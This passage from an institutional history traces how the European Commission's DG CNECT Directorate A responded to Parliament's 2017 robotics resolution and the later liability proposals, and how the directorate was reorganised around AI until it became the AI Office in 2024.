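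Viola probably also wrote the European Commission's *The future of robotics and artificial intelligence in Europe*, a blog post introducing a speech on the report. A surviving copy of the introduction has no byline, but its writer describes presenting the Commission's "first reaction" at a seminar in Parliament, which fits Viola's appearance there. This was probably the press seminar that Parliament held on 7 and 8 February, which euRobotics' *Media seminar on Civil law on Robotics* covers.

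In the plenary debate, the research commissioner, Carlos Moedas, answered for the Commission. He called the report crucial and agreed that Europe needed a coherent approach, but did not promise the directive. He pointed out that EU rules on machinery, product safety and data protection already applied to robots, and that new rules on medical devices and drones were coming. The Commission was also reviewing the Product Liability Directive and consulting on liability for autonomous systems. Moedas wanted more testing and experience before deciding on a legal framework.

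The Parliament Magazine reported that Moedas also spoke at length about SPARC. He presented the partnership as evidence that the Commission had long taken robotics seriously. The Commission was thus using Directorate A's funding programme to defend itself against the charge that it had done too little.

The Commission had three months to reply formally. Its written response is listed as SP(2017)310 in the procedure file reproduced by Parltrack, a website that tracks Parliament's work. The Commission did not go on to propose a robotics directive. In 2018, after it had published an AI strategy, Viola told members of Parliament that the Commission was preparing no follow-up legislation before its term ended, according to Agence Europe's *Roberto Viola defends Commission's strategy on artificial intelligence to MEPs*. The "first steps" he had promised were studies, consultations and guidelines.

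The table classifies what the Commission did in the years after each request as its response. Besides DG CNECT, the main departments were DG JUST, which handles justice and civil law, and DG GROW, which handles industry and the internal market.

| Request | Commission's response | Main department |
|---|---|---|
| More support for robotics research | Accepted in principle | DG CNECT |
| Directive on civil liability | Deferred, then split into two proposals | DG JUST and DG GROW |
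| Compulsory insurance and a fund | Deferred, then left out of both proposals | DG JUST |
| Register of advanced robots | Declined, but a database of AI systems followed | DG CNECT |
| European agency | Declined, but an office inside the Commission followed | DG CNECT |
| Ethical charter | Replaced by the Commission's own guidelines | DG CNECT |
| Electronic personality | Declined | DG JUST |

The division of work made sense because DG GROW already handled product liability and DG JUST had expertise in civil law. It also meant that DG CNECT did not lead on the subject Parliament cared about most. The resolution increased political pressure for AI rules but did not make Directorate A responsible for them.

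### What became of the requests

The Commission's May 2018 review of the Product Liability Directive found that the law still worked on the whole but that terms such as "product" and "defect" needed clarifying. In September 2022 the Commission proposed a revised directive and a separate AI Liability Directive.

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have applied to cases in which the victim has to prove fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a company had broken a relevant duty, a court could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that this fault had caused the system's output or its failure to produce an output. The victim would still have had to prove that the output or failure caused the damage. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did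 so later that year. Fault-based claims remain subject to national law.

The revised Product Liability Directive did pass, in October 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely and technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult.

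This deals with much of the problem Parliament described in 2017. The owner of the care robot might no longer have to show exactly what went wrong inside it. But under the directive, producers are still liable only if the product is defective, not for every accident involving a robot.

The EU has no general insurance requirement for robots, and the insurance industry opposed one from the start. On the day of the vote, Nicolas Jeanmart of the trade association Insurance Europe argued that compulsory insurance needs plenty of claims data, standardised products and enough insurers willing to take on the risk. He thought robotics had none of these (EUbusiness, 2017). The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would only have required the Commission to look at insurance again some years later.

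Self-driving cars are a partial exception, because compulsory motor insurance already applies to cars. The EU has no compensation fund for robots either. The revised Product Liability Directive merely allows member states to use or create compensation schemes for victims who cannot recover their losses because nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent.

The AI Act provides for an EU database of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or education. It records types of system, whereas Parliament wanted a register linking each robot to its insurance or fund. The database helps authorities and the public see which systems are in use, but it would not help an accident victim find out who should pay. Drone registration comes closer to Parliament's idea, because the operators of most drones have had to register since the end of 2020.

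The Commission did not adopt the codes and licences in Parliament's charter. An expert group it appointed published voluntary ethics guidelines for AI in April 2019, and several similar principles later became part of the AI Act. The act contains rules on human oversight and automatic record-keeping for high-risk systems, and on telling people when they are dealing with an AI system. These resemble Parliament's calls for human control, black boxes and recognisable robots, though other bodies made such calls too. The act's rules are binding, unlike the charter's code for engineers, which was to be voluntary.

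Parliament wanted an agency of regulators and outside experts that would advise EU and national authorities, monitor robots across sectors and recommend new rules. The agency might also have run the register. The Commission never proposed one, and the AI Office is the nearest equivalent.

The European Commission describes the AI Office as "the centre of AI expertise across the EU", which is close to what Parliament had requested. But the AI Office is not a separate legal entity, and its director answers to Viola. An agency would have had its own budget and been more independent of the department that funds the industry. However, Parliament's agency would mostly have given advice, while the AI Office helps to enforce a law. Most of the general-purpose models it supervises have no physical body, so they would not have counted as smart robots under Parliament's definition.

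## How the directorate was renamed and reorganised around AI

The Commission brought AI into Directorate A in stages. It added AI to the name of the robotics unit in 2016. The directorate took on the job of writing AI policy in 2017 and 2018, while it was still called "Digital Industry". The Commission added AI to the directorate's name in 2018 or early 2019, and turned the directorate into the AI Office in June 2024.

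Besides Khalil Rouhana and Lucilla Sioli, three officials matter here. Juha Heikkilä led the robotics unit from 2014, Cécile Huet was his deputy and later led the unit, and Kilian Gross headed the unit that drafted the AI Act.

| Date | Directorate A and its director | Unit for robotics and AI research | Unit for AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2012 | Components and Systems, Rouhana | A2 Robotics, L. Král | None |
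| July 2016 | Digital Industry, Rouhana | A1 Robotics and AI, Heikkilä | None |
| May 2018 | Digital Industry, Sioli | A1, Heikkilä | A1, with A2 |
| By March 2019 | AI and Digital Industry, Sioli | A1, Heikkilä | A1, with A2 |
| January 2020 | AI and Digital Industry, Sioli | A1, Heikkilä | A2, Gross |
| 2021 | AI and Digital Industry, Sioli | A1 Robotics and AI: Innovation and Excellence, Huet (acting) | A2 AI Policy Development and Coordination, Gross |
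| June 2024 | AI Office, Sioli | A1 Excellence in AI and Robotics, Huet | A2 AI Regulation and Compliance, Gross |
| January 2026 | AI Office, Sioli | A1 Excellence in AI and Robotics, Huet | A2, after Gross's move to Directorate C |

### The reorganisation of July 2016

DG CNECT reorganised on 1 July 2016, four years to the day after it began work, according to *Reorganisation of DG CNCT as from 1 July 2016*, a notice from EPoSS. Directorate A probably became "Digital Industry" that day. The name was in use by 9 September, when unit A2 put it on the European Commission's background paper for the round table on digitising industry. On 30 November, Rouhana spoke as director of "Digital Industry" at a debate on robotics and AI, alongside speakers from Siemens and Google, according to the programme of the European Internet Forum (2016), which brings together members of Parliament and companies.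 He became deputy director-general the next day.

AI entered the robotics unit's name at about the same time. At a conference in Lisbon on 21 October 2015, Heikkilä (2015) gave his title as "Head of Unit Robotics" in *Horizon 2020 ICT Robotics Work Programme 2016–2017*. On 7 July 2016, six days after the reorganisation, Huet (2016) gave her title as deputy head of "Unit A1 Robotics and AI" in *Robotics in the EU programme*, a set of slides for French applicants. The reorganisation is by far the most likely occasion for the change.

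AI was therefore in the unit's name seven months before Parliament voted on its robotics resolution, so the vote cannot have prompted the name. Parliament's earlier work might have played some part, since Mady Delvaux's draft report appeared a month before the reorganisation. But the unit also had its own reasons, because "AI" reasonably described much of the research it already funded.

The new name initially changed little about what the unit funded. Huet's slides advertised €85 million in robotics calls that closed in April 2017. The money was for work including better perception, robots that make more of their own decisions, systems that can check their own behaviour, and shared facilities for safety certification. None of the calls was for AI as a separate subject. About €5 million went to supporting activities, including competitions, standards and regulation.

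Heikkilä's background was closer to AI than to mechanical engineering. He had a doctorate in linguistics from Cambridge and had worked at the University of Helsinki on computational linguistics, the study of language using computers. He joined the Commission in 1998, became deputy head of the unit in 2008 and head in May 2014, according to EU Agenda's profile of him for a November 2016 event on AI and ethics.

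### How AI policy reached the directorate

On 16 May 2017, three months after Parliament's vote, Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker wrote to the incoming digital commissioner, Mariya Gabriel, to set out her tasks. In *Mission Letter* (Juncker, 2017), he asked her to help complete the digital single market, improve cybersecurity and support the media industry, among other things. He named the cloud, the internet of things and big data as promising technologies, but did not mention AI or robots. AI was nonetheless on the department's agenda that spring. The Commission's review of its digital strategy, adopted six days before the letter, discussed AI briefly, and Juncker told Gabriel to build on that review.

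The European Council, the meeting of the member states' heads of state or government, changed this on 19 October 2017. It called for a sense of urgency about AI and other emerging technologies, and invited the Commission to put forward a European approach to AI by early 2018. This was much broader than Parliament's request for a directive on liability. DG JUST and DG GROW already handled liability, but an "approach" could include research money, skills, data and ethics, and no department had an established claim to all of these. The European Council did not choose a department.

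The Commission answered on 25 April 2018 with its strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, which covered investment, the effects of AI on work and education, and ethics and law. Huet's later presentation, *Robotics in the European AI Strategy*, gives the main investment figures. The Commission was to invest €1.5 billion in AI from 2018 to 2020, a 70% increase in annual spending, and hoped that public and private investment across Europe would then reach €20 billion a year. The plans included an "AI-on-demand platform", a network of digital innovation hubs for AI, and closer links between research centres. Directorate A had been working on hubs since 2016, and the Commission had met possible builders of the platform in December 2017.

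Heikkilä's unit was "instrumental in developing the AI strategy", according to OECD.AI's profile of him. A second biography, from the research association Knowledge4Innovation, describes Robotics and Artificial Intelligence as the unit that "develops the Commission policy and activities" in AI. Biographies tend to flatter their subjects, and "instrumental" could mean anything from drafting the strategy to supplying a few pages. Still, both biographies indicate that the unit had moved from funding research to writing policy.

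In June 2018 the Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI, with 52 members from companies, universities and civil society. The group wrote and was responsible for the ethics guidelines of April 2019. According to OECD.AI, Unit A1 "engaged" with the group, which probably means that officials organised some of the work and brought the results back to the Commission.

The Coordinated Plan on AI of December 2018 set out what the Commission and the member states would do together, and unit A2 had at least as good a claim to credit for it as A1. The Commission prepared the plan through its existing group of member-state representatives on digitising industry, which by then had "AI" in its title (Council of the EU, 2018). The group first discussed how to carry out the AI strategy on 18 June 2018. A2 was in charge of the industrial strategy that the group served. *Kilian Gross*, a biography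 published by the Washington think tank ITIF, credits A2 with developing the plan, while OECD.AI gives A1 a leading part in it.

Both accounts could be correct, as A1 may have supplied the knowledge of AI and A2 the contacts in national ministries. Either way, the Commission could add AI to an existing industrial channel to the member states instead of building a new one.

### When "Artificial Intelligence" entered the directorate's name

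The best evidence for the date comes from Sioli's biographies. An undated biography from the European Internet Forum lists her as director for "Digital Industry", but already responsible for "policy development in the area of artificial intelligence". AI policy comes last among her duties, after the partnerships with industry.

By March 2019, when she was due to speak at the South by Southwest festival in Texas, she was director for "Artificial Intelligence and Digital Industry". The festival's biography of her is almost identical to the earlier one, except that AI policy now appears higher up, beside the strategy for digitising industry. The directorate was evidently already responsible for AI policy before AI was added to its name.

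The earliest possible date is less certain. Salzburg Global's profile of Sioli, last updated on 30 May 2018, still lists her as "Director for Digital Industry". But it also lists her as head of her old Knowledge Base unit, so some of the text was outdated and the title may have been too. The change most likely happened between June 2018 and March 2019.

An old copy of Wikipedia's article on DG CNECT suggests an earlier date, because its list of directorates for 2017 gives the new name with Rouhana as director. Rouhana is very unlikely to have led the directorate under that name, since the Commission still called it "Digital Industry" when he was promoted at the end of 2016, and Sioli then held the post under the same name. An editor most likely added the new name to an older list without changing the year or the director.

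The directorate's new name could have been a quick response to Parliament's resolution if it dates from 2017. If it dates from late 2018 or early 2019, it came after the AI strategy and probably recognised work that the directorate was already doing.

DG CNECT also created a more senior role for artificial intelligence at about this time. Eric Badiqué, who had helped prepare the department's research programmes, became its Adviser for Artificial Intelligence in March 2019, according to Bruegel's *Eric Badiqué*.

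### Research in A1, policy in A2

The next change followed a promise by Ursula von der Leyen. In July 2019, as the candidate for Commission President, she said she would propose legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI within her first 100 days in office. She took office on 1 December. In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper, a consultation document that set out options for legislation, rather than a legislative proposal.

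Gross had taken over unit A2 on 16 January, according to the *CV of Kilian Gross* from ZEW, a German economic research institute. He had spent the previous years in Commissioner Günther Oettinger's cabinet, working mainly on anti-fraud policy and personnel. ZEW states that his unit drafted the White Paper. He had led the unit for only about five weeks when the paper came out, so much of the drafting must have happened before he arrived.

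The White Paper had two halves. The "ecosystem of excellence" covered research, investment and helping companies use AI, and OECD.AI describes it as work by Heikkilä's unit. The "ecosystem of trust" covered regulation. A2 presumably led that half, since it later prepared the AI Act, which the Commission proposed on 21 April 2021.

The Commission seems to have given AI policy to A2, its existing unit for industrial digitisation, and then renamed the unit, some time between early 2020 and the spring of 2021, rather than splitting A1 to create a new unit. ITIF's biography of Gross calls him head of "Artificial Intelligence Policy Development and Coordination", then in the next line describes his unit as responsible for "Technologies and Systems for Digitizing Industry". At that point the unit was preparing the AI proposal while still setting up innovation hubs and managing research projects.

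A1 kept the research. By 2021 it had become "Robotics & AI – Innovation & Excellence", with Huet as acting head. Heikkilä had moved on to become Adviser for Artificial Intelligence, responsible for international work.

Huet's 2021 presentation to roboticists illustrates how the two units' work overlapped, since A1 funded the research of some people in her audience and A2 had written the rules she was explaining. Under the proposed law, AI would count as high-risk if it served as a safety component in a product that already needed an outside safety assessment, as some machinery and medical devices do. She also encouraged the roboticists to join a new partnership for AI, data and robotics, which took over from SPARC, the 2014 robotics partnership. Robotics researchers now had to apply for money alongside specialists in AI and data.

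The arrangement only partly separated the officials who gave grants to companies from those who wrote rules for them, because both groups answered to Sioli, who was responsible for promoting European AI as well as regulating it.

AI was still not the directorate's only large subject. In 2022 Sioli was also responsible for semiconductor policy, according to a biography from the conference Applied Machine Learning Days. The Commission proposed the European Chips Act that February, and Gross led the legal team that prepared and negotiated it, according to EBRAINS's *Kilian Gross* (2025).

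### The directorate becomes the AI Office

The AI Office existed in law before it had its own structure. The Commission's founding decision of January 2024 took effect on 21 February. On 16 April, however, *EU Whoiswho* (2024), the EU Publications Office's official directory, still listed Directorate A as "Artificial Intelligence and Digital Industry" and had no separate entry for an AI office within DG CNECT.

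The Commission presented the new structure on 29 May. It was restructuring the former Directorate A into the AI Office, as Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024) reported the next day. Gross's new post began on 16 June, according to IAPP's *Kilian Gross*, which is probably when the structure took effect. Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024) lists five units:

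- AI and robotics, under Huet;
- regulation and compliance, under Gross;
- AI safety, whose head the Commission had yet to appoint;
- AI innovation and policy coordination, under Małgorzata Nikowska;
- AI for the benefit of society, under Martin Bailey.

The post of chief scientific adviser was also vacant.

Sioli, Gross and Huet worked on much the same subjects as before. Gross's unit kept its code, A2, and moved from negotiating the AI Act to applying it. It prepared guidance and further legal acts, supported the writing of codes of practice, and followed the work on technical standards. Huet's unit continued to fund research.

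Before the safety unit was created, nobody in Directorate A had the job of examining the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities. According to Agence Europe, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told a member of Parliament who had asked about Anthropic's Mythos model that most of the unit's 40-odd staff in 2026 had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. She added that complying with the office's requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models would become mandatory in August 2026.

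The AI Office grew from about 60 staff in 2024 to about 140 now, roughly the size the Commission had planned. DG CNECT had 852 employees in 2025, according to a copy of Wikipedia's *Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology*, so about one in six of the department's staff now work in the office.

### Where chips and photonics went

None of the five units of June 2024 dealt with chips or photonics, the subjects for which the Commission had set up Directorate A. Those subjects went to Directorate C, which was still called "Digital Excellence and Science Infrastructure" in April 2024. By 16 November 2025 it had become "Enabling and Emerging Technologies", according to the EU Publications Office's *EU Whoiswho* (2025). The chips and photonics units probably moved when the AI Office took its new form in June 2024, since they no longer had an obvious place in Directorate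 A.

Gross, then deputy director of the AI Office, followed them later. MLex's *Kilian Gross named director for emerging digital technologies at EU Commission* (2025) reported on 26 November that the Commission had appointed him director for enabling and emerging technologies. The Wikipedia article, which uses the Commission's organisation chart of 1 January 2026, lists him in the post. His directorate covers semiconductors, photonics, supercomputing and quantum technology. He is responsible for carrying out the Chips Act, whose legal team he had led, and for preparing its revision.

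Under the new boundary, some AI work falls outside the AI Office, which supervises the most capable models. The neighbouring Directorate C's responsibilities include the AI Factories, which give companies and researchers access to supercomputers for developing European AI models.

Robotics stayed with AI. An undated staff list from EU Matrix names Huet as head of A1, "Excellence in Artificial Intelligence and Robotics", within the AI Office. The European Commission's page on Virkkunen's cabinet likewise lists "Excellence in AI and Robotics" separately from enabling and emerging technologies. Of the four technical units on the European Commission's *Connect organisation chart* (2012), only the robotics unit has a subject that still appears in the name of a Directorate A unit.
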